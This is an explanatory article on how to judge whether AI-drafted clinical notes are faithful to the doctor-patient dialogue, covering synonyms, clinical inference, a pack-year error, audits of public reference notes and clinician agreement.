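# Faithfulness of abstractive medical summaries: synonyms, copying and how to score them

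## Why a doctor's note does not use the patient's words

A clinical note is the record a clinician files after seeing a patient. Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, which is software that records and transcribes the visit, then drafts a note with a language model for the clinician to correct and sign. The people who buy and build this software want to know how often its drafts contain something that nobody said. This is hard to count because a good note replaces the patient's words with medical terms. When a patient reports being "short of breath", the note uses "dyspnea", which means the same thing. When a patient mentions taking "Zestril", the note uses "lisinopril", the drug in Zestril tablets. Someone who searches the transcript for the note's terms will find neither, and may well conclude that the software made them up.

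### From conversation to note

The input is the source dialogue, a transcript of the conversation between clinician and patient. The output is usually a SOAP note, which *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert writing tasks, describes as the most common way to document a medical visit. The letters stand for the note's four parts. The subjective part contains what the patient reports, such as symptoms and past illnesses. The objective part contains what the clinician observes or measures, including examination findings and laboratory results. The assessment gives the diagnosis, or the clinician's best impression so far, and the plan lists the tests, treatment and follow-up. Some record systems use other headings for much the same content, such as "history of present illness" for the patient's story.

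A medical note is much shorter than the conversation it summarises. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) used 6,862 recorded visits, each with a SOAP note drafted by a trained annotator. The conversations averaged about 1,500 words and the notes 320. Each sentence in a note drew on nearly four utterances on average, since a single fact may come out over several questions and answers. Transcription only has to be true to what people said. Writing the note also takes judgement about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of ambient voice technology.

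*MedicalSum* (Michalopoulos, Williams and colleagues, 2022) defines an extractive summary as one made of passages copied from the source, and an abstractive summary as one that can use words and phrases the source does not contain. Clinical notes are abstractive. In the corpus of Krishna and colleagues, 24% of the words and 68% of the two-word sequences in an average note do not occur in the conversation. The new words include stock chart phrases as well as medical synonyms. In a small experiment, the same researchers compared two texts with the correct, human-written note. The first joined the utterances that annotators had marked as evidence for that note, unaltered, so it had the right facts in the language of the conversation. The second was a note drawn at random from the training data, so it was written in the language of the chart but described a different visit. The two texts had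 about the same word overlap with the correct note.

### Faithful is not the same as true

A note is faithful if the source dialogue supports its content, even if the wording differs. This idea comes from research on news summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source document does not support. The definition excludes paraphrases and information that a reader can infer from the document. Measuring support by checking whether the note's words appear in the dialogue is therefore a problem, because it can count rewording that keeps the meaning as unfaithful.

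A summary can be true without being faithful to its source. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London that does not give the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but not in the article. They call this a factual hallucination. They were inclined to allow such additions when they improve the summary, though they acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. This allowance has little practical value, because over 90% of the additions from outside the article in their own data were wrong. The case for tolerance looks even weaker in a medical record, because a later doctor reads the note as an account of what came up at the visit and cannot tell if a detail was a lucky guess.

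Researchers usually call invented content "hallucination", meaning a statement that the source dialogue either contradicts or neither supports nor implies. They often call a contradiction intrinsic and an unsupported addition extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that the source can neither support nor disprove an extrinsic addition. An omission is a relevant fact from the dialogue that the note leaves out. Omissions need a separate count because a note can be entirely faithful and still dangerously incomplete.

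Clinicians also draw conclusions that nobody voiced. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito Research (2026) give the example of a patient who describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, and whose note has "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). They accept this as a clinical inference, but they reject a family history of diabetes in the note of a patient who reported no family history, and any dose with no equivalent in the conversation. The boundary between inference and invention is debatable, but a made-up dose is clearly an invention.

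*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these faults are. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had drafted from 25 primary-care consultations, under 18 different prompts and workflows. Two doctors read each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) had invented content, and the reviewers judged 44% of those serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Omissions affected 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and about one in six of these was serious. These rates pool good prompts with bad ones, so they do not describe any particular product. The breakdown by type is more useful. Of the sentences with invented content, 43% were outright fabrications and another 30% were errors of negation,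 in which a "no" was wrongly dropped or added.

### Why clinicians change the words

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an ambient scribe in routine outpatient care. One of the most common reasons for editing was to make a draft more specific or complete, which 25 of the 30 mentioned. Some of these edits add detail, such as which bone is broken in a "fractured wrist", and others change the vocabulary. One specialist asks patients whether they have black stool, but wants the note to read "patient denies melena". Melena is stool blackened by digested blood, which is what worries the doctor, but iron tablets can also blacken stool. The rewording is safe when the answer is no, because a patient without black stool doesn't have melena.

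The same specialist's example also shows that doctors record pertinent negatives, which are symptoms whose absence helps rule out a disease, so a "no" or "denies" in a note is seldom filler. Several of those interviewed said they had to add pertinent negatives that the software had missed.

Brevity is often given as a reason. "I get short of breath when I climb the stairs" is ten words, while "dyspnea on exertion" is three, and a clinician may have to read a long chart in the few minutes before a visit. One interviewee complained that the drafts are "too wordy and paragraphy".

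Patients can now read their notes, but the clinicians in the study mostly wrote for other clinicians, and one recalled being taught that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". A fixed term saves the next doctor from working out what a patient meant by "sugar" or "a funny turn". Generic drug names also help, because a drug such as lisinopril has more than one brand name and a reader who knows the generic name doesn't need to know them all. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 notes with their edits, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians changed "Lexapro" to its generic name, "escitalopram".

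Coding is the reason least visible to patients. To bill for a visit, the clinic must translate it into standard codes for diagnoses and services, and the note has to justify those codes. "Hypertension" serves this purpose better than "blood pressure" because it names a diagnosis that has a code. In the interviews, 25 of the 30 clinicians brought up coding, legal or evidentiary reasons for their edits. A neurosurgeon described making sure that the history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy to meet an insurer's criteria for an operation.

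Plain language such as "short of breath" is still not an error in a chart, and one clinician preferred more understandable wording for the summary that patients take home.

Translation between lay and medical wording is also only a small part of the clinician's editing. In the 200-note study, it accounted for 7.2% of the edits, while 40% concerned tests, procedures and orders. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections, using a dictionary of 71,386 lay-to-clinical pairs. They counted a replacement when a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent newly appeared there, as with "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". They found 7,576 replacements, which they put at about 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted. (Their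 deletion counts for the four kinds of section add up to just over a million, which would make it 0.7%.) The clinicians mostly condensed and reorganised the text.

These low percentages show only how much rewording was left for the clinician, not how much happens between the conversation and the chart, because both studies compare the final note with the software's draft rather than with the dialogue. The software had probably done much of the rewording already, since the drafts in the larger study contained more matches for clinical terms than for lay ones, about 4.5 million against 3.8 million. The counting rule also misses a replacement if the clinical term already appeared elsewhere in the section.

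### A catalogue of synonyms

Medicine has so many names for the same things that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains a catalogue of them, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). It merges vocabularies from different organizations, including SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs. The catalogue is organized by concept, which NLM defines as a single meaning together with every name for it, "whether formal or casual, verbose or abbreviated". NLM's *The Metathesaurus* gives the example of "atrial fibrillation", "AF" and "AFib", which all belong to one concept. Each concept has an identifier, the letter C followed by seven digits, so a program that looks up two different words and gets the same identifier can treat them as synonyms. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept,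 according to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). NLM's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* notes that the synonym groups help software translate between vocabularies and identify meaning in text, and the second use is the one that matters for scoring notes.

### Five notes from one dialogue

A small example shows what a score has to account for. Suppose the patient says in the source dialogue, "I get short of breath when I climb the stairs. I take Zestril for my blood pressure. No vomiting." A summarizer might write any of these five notes.

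| Note | Text | How it differs | Would a clinician accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short of breath when I climb the stairs. Take Zestril for blood pressure. No vomiting. | Copied from the dialogue | Yes |
| B | Dyspnea on exertion. Takes lisinopril for hypertension. No emesis. | Reworded; the clinician's own note | Yes |
| C | Short of breath when I climb the stairs. Take Zestril 20 mg for blood pressure. No vomiting. | Note A with an invented dose | No |
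| D | Short of breath when I climb the stairs. Take Zestril for blood pressure. Vomiting. | Note A without "No" | No |
| E | Dyspnea on exertion. Takes lisinopril for hypertension. Emesis. | Note B without "No" | No |

Note A reads like a transcript, and a clinician would probably tidy it before signing, but everything in it is what the patient said. Note B is what the clinician wrote, so it also serves as the reference note, the standard with which a generated note can be compared. ("Exertion" is a little wider than stairs, and "hypertension" goes a short step beyond "my blood pressure"; a clinician would let both pass.)

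The dose in Note C is an extrinsic invention. It is hard to spot because 20 mg is an ordinary dose of Zestril, and it might even match the patient's chart. In that case the note would be true but still unfaithful, like the summary with the right election year. If the patient takes 10 mg, the wrong dose may end up in the next prescription.

Notes D and E each lack one short word, so they assert a symptom that the patient denied. This contradicts the dialogue, which makes it invented content rather than an omission, and it could send the next doctor looking for the cause of vomiting that never happened. The example contains no omissions, because all five notes cover all three things the patient mentioned.

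A useful score must accept A and B and reject C, D and E. This is hard because overlap with the dialogue's wording is misleading. A scorer that rejects every word missing from the dialogue will reject Note B, which is faithful but shares almost no words with it. If the scorer instead accepts every word found in the dialogue, it will accept Note D, which is false even though it consists entirely of the patient's words. The first mistake can be large in practice. When Vachhani and colleagues told a language model to mark as hallucinated anything the transcript did not state directly, it flagged an average of 35.2% of the content of 100 generated notes, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

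## Deciding which changes of wording are acceptable

Suppose a patient says "I take a blood pressure pill" and the note has "hypertension". One scorer calls this an invention because nobody named the diagnosis, while another accepts it because high blood pressure is the usual reason for such a pill. They will report different error rates for the same note, although neither has misread it. Scorers therefore need a written rule for each type of rewording before they start, illustrated with a phrase from a dialogue and a phrase from a note.

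Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito Research published one such set of rules in April 2026, in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They sort the statements in a note into five tiers:

- Tier 1 is a direct statement. The patient says "I have a headache" and the note has "headache".
- Tier 2 is a rewording, either a paraphrase (2a) or a swap between a drug's trade name and its generic name (2b).
- Tier 3 is a clinical inference, such as the "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) drawn from burning pain and antacids.
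- Tier 4, which they call "speculated overreach", is a statement with no basis in the dialogue.
- Tier 5 is a contradiction of the dialogue.

The scorer accepts tiers 1 to 3 and rejects tiers 4 and 5, though the last two overlap in practice. The example for tier 4, a family history of diabetes in the note of a patient who reported none, is surely a contradiction. The overlap doesn't affect the total, but it would make separate counts of the two tiers less reliable. Separate counts are useful because the two errors need different checks, as *CuraView* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical documents, illustrates. A scorer can prove a contradiction by pointing to the conflicting passage, but has to search the whole source to confirm that it never mentions a pure invention.

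### A rule for each class

The five tiers are too coarse in two places. None of them covers a term broader or narrower than the patient's own, and stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" are in the same tier as diagnoses. The table below lists these cases separately.

| Class | In the dialogue | In the note | Augnito tier | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact synonym | "No vomiting" | "Without emesis" | 2a | Accept |
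| Brand and generic name | "Zestril" | "Lisinopril" | 2b | Accept after looking the drug up |
| Lay description to clinical term | Pain "after I eat" | "Postprandial pain" | 2a | Accept if the description covers the term's whole meaning |
| Broader term | "Zestril" | "Blood pressure medication" | None | Accept, but record the lost detail |
| Narrower term | "I get dizzy" | "Vertigo" | None | Reject unless the dialogue supplies the extra meaning |
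| Clinical inference | "I take a blood pressure pill" | "Hypertension" | 3 | Count separately |
| Conventional phrase | An ordinary conversation, with no comment on how the patient looks | "In no acute distress" | 3 | Accept only from a list agreed beforehand |
| Invention | No mention of cancer in the family | "Family history of colorectal cancer" | 4 | Reject |
| Contradiction | "No vomiting" | "Emesis" | 5 | Reject |

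The Augnito rule treats a drug's trade and generic names as equivalent under all circumstances. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, uses a slightly more careful rule. If a model names an active ingredient that the prescription does not state, this counts as a fabrication only if the ingredient is wrong. The scorer therefore has to look up the drug, which is worth the effort. For example, Zestril contains only lisinopril, but the similarly named Zestoretic also contains a diuretic, so a note that changed "Zestoretic" to "lisinopril" would omit one of the patient's two drugs.

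The scorer should check whether a lay description covers everything the clinical term means. "After I eat" covers all of "postprandial". "Goes up into my chest", which the Augnito researchers accept as "retrosternal radiation", is slightly looser, because "retrosternal" means behind the breastbone and the patient only said "chest", but few clinicians would object. A measurement can also justify a term. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) describe a note-checking system they built at the health company Optum. Its rules accept "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) when the dialogue has "heart rate of 120".

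A broader term is safe to assert, since anyone who takes Zestril takes a blood pressure medication. But it loses detail, which the scorer should record as a possible omission. Fatehi and colleagues do this for test results, so "labs reviewed" does not count as covering a haemoglobin value given in the dialogue. A narrower term is riskier because it adds information. When the patient denies a symptom, however, the narrower term is the safer one. If a patient reports no black stools, the summary can say "denies melena", but "denies gastrointestinal bleeding" would be too broad, because a patient can bleed without noticing anything.

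Conventional phrases are harder to judge, because often no words in the dialogue correspond to them. The Augnito researchers accept "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. Yet they accept the phrase on this ground in their own sample case, where the transcript contains no vital signs. A strict scorer will often flag such phrases. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, tested an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether a statement is supported) on 40 notes from a public collection. After clinicians had ruled on every disagreement, 75 false alarms remained, most of them accepted conventions: a normal examination in stock wording, a plural turned into "bilateral", or a paraphrase of the patient's story.

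The same researchers inserted "cranial nerves II–XII intact" into notes as an example of a fabrication. That phrase is just as conventional, but it reports a specific examination, and a later doctor could rely on it to rule out a stroke. A sensible list would therefore allow general impressions that anyone in the room could form and exclude every finding that requires examining the patient.

### What a scorer must always flag

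Because tier 3 is so permissive, *Beyond Literal Summarization* also has a fixed list of statements that a scorer must reject however plausible they sound:

- a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the dialogue;
- a diagnosis that nobody stated and that the symptoms do not suggest;
- a procedure or test that nobody mentioned;
- any detail that directly contradicts something said.

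The list is sound, but the paper does not apply it consistently. It counts an order for an HbA1c (a blood test for diabetes) as a valid inference if the patient has classic symptoms of diabetes, even when nobody in the conversation mentioned the test. In the sample case, it accepts "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" as standard care, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. The same sentence of the note also suggests an upper endoscopy, which must be flagged under the third item on the list because nobody mentioned that procedure.

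"Inference" here covers both diagnoses and test orders. A diagnosis is a conclusion about the patient's body, which symptoms can support. A test order is a report of something the doctor did or decided, and symptoms can show only that a good doctor might have ordered the test. If the note lists an HbA1c that nobody ordered, the next clinician may wait for a result that will never come. The Optum system's instructions for writing notes are firmer: plausible management language that nobody discussed "is a fabrication, not a reasonable inference". A scorer should adopt that rule for the whole plan section and allow clinical inference only in statements about the patient's condition.

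### Synonyms that change the meaning

The hardest errors to spot look like ordinary translation into medical language, such as changing "dizzy" to "vertigo". The Bárány Society, the international body for specialists in balance disorders, defines vertigo as a feeling of self-motion when no such motion is occurring. It defines dizziness as disturbed spatial orientation *without* a false sense of motion, according to *Impact of Common Dizziness Associated Symptoms on Dizziness Handicap in Older Adults*. These definitions are mutually exclusive. In the vocabulary cancer researchers use for side effects, however, "dizziness" includes vertigo, light-headedness and unsteadiness, as *Vestibulotoxicity Associated With Platinum-Based Chemotherapy in Survivors of Cancer* notes. Under either vocabulary, the change adds a sensation of movement that the patient did not report. It may also lead the next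 doctor to suspect an inner-ear problem when the cause is low blood pressure.

If the patient says "the room spins", the scorer can accept "vertigo". The scorer should also accept "vertigo" as a copied word when the patient uses it unprompted, though the patient may not mean true vertigo. *Association of Head Injury, Neck Injury or Acoustic Trauma*, a study of Ménière's disease in Finland, warns that patients describe dizziness unclearly and inconsistently, and that the Finnish word for vertigo also covers dizziness and balance problems. This is one reason to keep the patient's own word when the dialogue doesn't make its meaning clear.

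A summary can use the right medical term and still change how certain the clinician was. If a doctor says "I think this is viral" and it is written up as "viral infection", a guess becomes a finding. On the scoring scale in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a summary gets full marks for accuracy only if "hedged findings stay hedged", and one finding stated more confidently than in the clinician's own summary is enough to lower the score to three out of five. The note-writing prompt in *AegisVox* (2026), a system for processing long recordings, also requires the model to preserve uncertainty as well as negation.

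Clinicians seem to care about this too. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the software's drafts with the final notes across 62,811 note sections. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedging where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed all of it in 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The result needs some caution because the list of hedging terms included words as ordinary as "or" and "if". The study also did not use the dialogues, so it cannot show whether the software dropped a doubt the doctor had expressed aloud or the doctor became more cautious when writing.

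The Augnito sample case contains this error. The five-tier table gives "Likely PUD" as its example of an acceptable inference, but the assessment in the sample note has "Peptic ulcer disease" without "likely", and the researchers accept that too. The doctor in the transcript said only that he wanted to check for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. A scorer can avoid the inconsistency by accepting an inferred diagnosis only if the note marks it as likely, suspected or provisional.

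Rewording can also change whether a problem sounds current or past. Gupta and colleagues give the example of "history of" in front of a problem that the patient still has. A clinician could read "history of asthma" as meaning that the asthma has gone.

#### The pack-year example

The sample note also has an error that is easy to miss because the number looks right. The patient says he quit smoking about ten years ago and "smoked for about fifteen years before that". In the note this becomes "Former smoker with a 15 pack-year history, quit 10 years ago."

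A pack-year is a measure of how much someone has smoked, not of how long. It is the number of packs per day multiplied by the number of years:

pack-years = packs per day × years of smoking

The note's figure is correct only if the patient smoked one pack a day, and nobody in the transcript asked how much he smoked. Fifteen years at half a pack a day is 7.5 pack-years, and fifteen years at two packs a day is 30. The American Cancer Society's *New Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Urge More to Get LDCT* gives the example of a woman who smoked two packs a day when she was young and quit at 30 with a history of 20 pack-years, which takes only ten years at that rate. Potter (2024), in *Pack Year Smoking History*, treats the two as separate measures and studies whether years of smoking should replace pack-years in deciding who qualifies for lung cancer screening.

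The mistake could affect this patient's care. In *Screening for Lung Cancer* (2021), the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The sample note gives his age as 54, and he quit ten years ago, so his eligibility depends on how much he smoked. With 15 pack-years he does not qualify. If he smoked 27 cigarettes a day, he has just over 20 pack-years and should be offered a scan, but a doctor who trusts the note will not offer one.

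Part of the danger is that a quick check finds support for the number. "Fifteen years" is in the dialogue, "15" is in the note, and both are about smoking. The fixed list mentions durations and doses but not amounts of this kind, so a scorer could easily pass the statement as a tier 2 paraphrase. The rule should be that a change of unit counts as a rewording only if the dialogue contains every number needed for the conversion. (The patient's age is not in the transcript either. It may come from his chart, so a scorer should find out what else the software received besides the conversation.)

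### Does a clinical inference count as an invention?

Most of the classes so far are uncontroversial once they are written down. The main dispute is over conclusions that are plausible and useful but were never stated.

Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) argue for the strict position in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, which describes software that drafts hospital discharge summaries from a patient's earlier notes. They consider faithfulness far more important in medicine than factual correctness, because unsupported content damages transparency "whether factual or not". They wanted clinicians to be able to trace what they read back to its source, which is impossible for an unsupported addition even if it is correct. The phrase that two of their systems most often made up was "no family history", and in many of these cases the family history in the source was blank, which may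 only mean that nobody asked.

From a clinical point of view, a note without inference is incomplete, because clinicians do not always tell the patient the conclusions that belong in the assessment. In the Augnito sample, the doctor stops the patient's ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, all without naming a diagnosis. If the note listed these actions but left the assessment empty, the next doctor would have to work out the reason for them. Vachhani and colleagues warn that developers who penalise inference will get notes that are faithful to the transcript but "clinically incomplete and potentially dangerous".

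The best evidence for the clinical side comes from physicians' own writing. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' discharge summaries from 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts. They used a language model to look for each fact in the earlier notes, under a strict rule that plausibility did not count as support. The notes supported only 18.8% of the physicians' facts, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries that two language models wrote from the same notes. If unsupported facts were scored as wrong, the models would appear far more reliable than the doctors.

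That comparison shows, as Dua and colleagues point out, that a lack of support in a source does not prove an error. It does not show that four-fifths of a physician's summary is inference, because a discharge summary contains decisions made that day, such as follow-up appointments, which no earlier note could include. The hospital database is also incomplete, as Shing and colleagues note in their own work with it.

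A good reply from the strict side is that a doctor's inference and a program's carry different authority. A doctor who writes "peptic ulcer disease" has examined the patient and is responsible for the diagnosis. When the software drafts the same words, the doctor may sign them in a hurry, and later readers will take them for the doctor's own judgement. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, note that inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar matters more than inferring that two speakers are related. On this view, the software should leave the diagnosis to the doctor, who can add it while editing. The clinical side can answer that the doctor then has to do work the software was supposed to save, and that a draft with an empty assessment scores best under a strict measure.

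The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because strict scorers can accept synonyms. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Thai clinical notes, uses a judge that allows lay language to become medical jargon but penalises inferred content. Fatehi and colleagues also accept clinically equivalent terms, but reject "hypertension" if the only evidence is that the patient takes blood pressure drugs. That is defensible, since doctors also prescribe some of these drugs, such as lisinopril, for heart failure. The case for "hypertension" is much stronger if the patient says "I take Zestril for my blood pressure". The Augnito sample requires no inference, because the doctor says aloud that hypertension is in the chart.

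### Counting inferences separately

The two sides can use the same results without first agreeing, as long as the scorer counts clinical inferences separately. Ramprasad and colleagues made an early case for this in their study of everyday conversations, which introduced the category "circumstantial inference" for statements with indirect but no direct evidence. This category made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by large language models and 1% of the errors in those by an older model, BART, a difference that a single error rate would have hidden.

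Fatehi and colleagues turn the idea into two scores. Their system first marks each statement as supported or unsupported, under the strict rule. It then sorts the unsupported statements into four categories: inaccurate data, information missing from the transcript, clinical reasoning, and cases that need review. The strict score counts all unsupported statements against the note, while the clinical score counts only inaccurate data and cases that need review. Suppose a note has 40 statements, of which 34 are supported, four are reasonable inferences and two are inventions. The strict score is 34/40, or 85%, and the clinical score is 38/40, or 95%, because it accepts the four inferences.

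The distinction made a practical difference in their data, which consisted of synthetic dialogues. Most notes that fell just short of the passing mark on the strict score had no statements in the two categories that count towards the clinical score.

One weakness of their categories is that "missing from the transcript" covers both reasonable assumptions and information that never came up, and neither counts against the clinical score. If the judge put a plausible invention in this category, it could therefore leave the score unchanged. The system guards against this by grading severity separately and rejecting any note with a critical unsupported statement, whatever its category. A simpler remedy is to keep the inference class small and treat every other unsupported statement as an invention unless it is on the list of conventional phrases.

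Scorers will also disagree about which class a statement belongs to. Gupta and colleagues found eight sentences where the reviewers confirmed a hallucination but disputed its type. They count inference and fabrication as types of hallucination and label benign additions separately. A report should therefore give the total number of unsupported statements as well as the breakdown, so that readers who distrust the line between inference and fabrication can use the total alone.

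### Five questions for each statement

A person or an LLM judge can apply these rules in the following order, taking one statement at a time and stopping at the first question that settles it.

1. **Does anything in the dialogue conflict with the statement?** If so, it is a contradiction. The scorer should read to the end, because patients correct themselves, and the corrected version is the one that counts.
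2. **Which passage supports the statement?** The passage can come from anywhere in the conversation: an allergy mentioned at the start can support a choice of drug at the end. If there is no such passage, the statement is an invention, unless it is on the agreed list of conventional phrases.
3. **Does the statement contain a specific detail that the dialogue lacks?** This covers a drug, dose, frequency, duration, quantity, test, procedure or examination finding. If it does, the statement is an invention, even if the rest of it is right.
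4. **Does the note's wording keep the meaning of the passage?** It may be broader but not narrower, or the reverse if the patient denied the symptom, and it must keep the same certainty and the same time. If it does, the statement is an acceptable rewording, and the scorer records any important detail it lost.
5. **Would a clinician draw this conclusion about the patient's condition from what was said?** If so, and if the note marks a diagnosis as provisional, it is a clinical inference and goes into the separate count. Otherwise it is an invention.

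"Emesis" for a patient who said "no vomiting" fails the first question. The "15 pack-year history" passes the second because there is a passage about smoking, but fails the third because the daily amount is missing. "Postprandial pain" passes the fourth. "Vertigo" for "dizzy" fails the fourth, and also the fifth, since no clinician would conclude from "dizzy" alone that the patient felt a spinning motion. "Probable hypertension", inferred only from a blood pressure pill, goes into the separate count.

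## Checking the reference notes and collecting clinicians' labels

The five questions compare a note with the source dialogue. Many scorers also compare it with a reference note, either because a good draft should resemble one or because the reference lists facts that a draft should contain. Both uses assume that the reference note is faithful to the dialogue. Note B in the example was designed to be faithful, but a real reference note comes from a clinician who saw the patient, knew the chart and may have been in a hurry. If it contains things that nobody said in the dialogue, a scorer who treats it as the answer key will mark down a faithful draft for omitting them.

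### What clinicians write that nobody said

Rewording explains only some of the differences between a reference note and its dialogue. Clinicians also record observations, measurements and conclusions that they didn't say aloud, copy details from the chart, and sometimes make mistakes.

Much of a reference note can be missing from the transcript. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, collected 45 recorded sessions of inpatient rehabilitation, each with the note that the therapist wrote as part of routine care. They split the notes into 862 claims, gave five language models the full transcript with one claim at a time, and asked whether the transcript supported the claim. They classed a claim as "beyond-transcript" if fewer than three models marked it as supported, and 475 claims (55%) fell into this group. The therapists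 had watched how a patient walked, measured the distance and judged how much help the patient needed, and they had little reason to say any of it aloud.

The 55% is less certain than it looks, because all five judge models agreed on only 381 of the 862 claims. Qwen3-235B, one of the summarizers in the study, had only the transcript to work from, yet its drafts contained 17% of the beyond-transcript claims. They contained 8% of the claims that all five judges rejected. Some of the claims that a bare majority rejected were therefore probably in the dialogue after all.

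The effect on a summarizer's score is still large. Qwen3-235B's drafts contained 64% of the claims that the transcript supported, but under 40% of all the therapists' claims. The second figure is lower because it also counts claims that the model could not have found in the transcript, such as a limp that nobody mentioned.

Rehabilitation is an extreme case, since so much of the work is watching people move. ACI-Bench is at the other end. It is a public collection of 207 simulated doctor-patient visits that many studies of note generation use. *ACI-BENCH* (2023) reports that annotators marked and then deleted the parts of each note that the transcript did not support, such as an unspoken reason for a treatment or a detail from an imaginary chart. They left some of this text in where deleting it would have damaged the note. The paper also warns that the transcripts contain speech-recognition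 errors. The software could turn "hydronephrosis" (a kidney swollen with urine) into "high flow nephrosis", and a scorer who trusted the transcript would then count the correct term as an invention.

This kind of cleaning misses some obvious mistakes. Gupta and colleagues quote an ACI-Bench reference note in which the doctor finds tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who came in about pain in the right arm.

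### Two audits of public reference notes

Two groups checked such notes systematically in 2026. Gupta and colleagues had three clinicians divide 40 ACI-Bench notes between them. The clinicians labelled every sentence as supported or not, then marked which facts the note had wrongly left out, using a list that a language model had extracted from the transcript. They found invented content in 44 of 1,878 sentences and marked 334 of 2,062 facts as missing. An adjudicator then ruled on every disagreement between these labels and the output of an LLM judge, which raised the totals to 102 sentences (5.4%) and 368 facts (17.8%). Of the 40 notes, 32 had at least one sentence with invented content, and all 40 wrongly omitted at least one fact.

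The increase from 44 to 102 should be interpreted cautiously. The adjudicator could see which labels came from the judge and may have been swayed by them, and the total also includes clinical inferences. But a clinician who later relabelled some of the notes without seeing the judge's output also marked more faults than the first clinician, so the first pass probably missed some.

The second audit, reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), covered 45 notes from ACI-Bench and 53 from PriMock57. PriMock57 is a set of 57 mock primary-care consultations in which seven clinicians interviewed actors given case cards (*PriMock57*, 2022). A language model, instructed not to penalise valid paraphrase, compared each note with its transcript and listed every discrepancy. It classed a discrepancy as material if it could change the patient's management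 or someone's understanding of the case. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in the PriMock57 notes and 7.1 in the ACI-Bench notes. Some of these discrepancies arose because the note left out the doctor's uncertainty. For example, one doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The two audits seem far apart until the omissions are separated from the rest.

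| | Gupta and colleagues, ACI-Bench | Fox and colleagues, ACI-Bench | Fox and colleagues, PriMock57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40 | 45 | 53 |
| Auditor | Clinicians, then an adjudicator who saw an LLM judge's output | One language model | One language model |
| What counts | Any sentence with invented content; any fact wrongly left out | Material discrepancies | Material discrepancies |
| Invented, wrong or overstated, per note | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
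| Missing facts, per note | 9.2 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

On ACI-Bench, the first kind of fault is about equally common in both audits, although this depends on which faults count as "material". With minor discrepancies included, the model found 7.7 such faults per note, three times the clinicians' figure. PriMock57 has more faults of every kind, partly because its notes are terse by design and partly because much of the unsupported text was removed from ACI-Bench's notes when the dataset was built. The share of notes with at least one fault is the least informative number in either audit, because it approaches 100% when the notes are long and the reader is strict.

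Fox and colleagues did test the system that extracts facts from transcripts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed from consultations they wrote themselves. This shows that the system seldom misses a fact, but the 100% figure depends on how often the auditing model flags errors in a correct note, which the test didn't measure.

Both groups have commercial interests. Gupta and colleagues work at Suki AI, which makes an ambient scribe, and Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. Each paper offers LLM judges as an alternative to comparing drafts with reference notes, so each group gains if the reference notes look bad. Both groups have released their labels, so readers can check them against the transcripts.

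### How far two clinicians agree

The relabelling in the Suki audit also shows how uncertain such labels are. A second clinician labelled 10 of the 40 notes. The two clinicians agreed on whether each of these notes contained any invented content, but often disagreed on which sentences did. Cohen's kappa for their sentence labels was 0.41 for invented content (95% interval 0.22 to 0.58) and 0.61 for omissions (0.49 to 0.71).

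Kappa measures how much better two people agree than they would by chance. A plain percentage won't do here because inventions are rare, so two people who both accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

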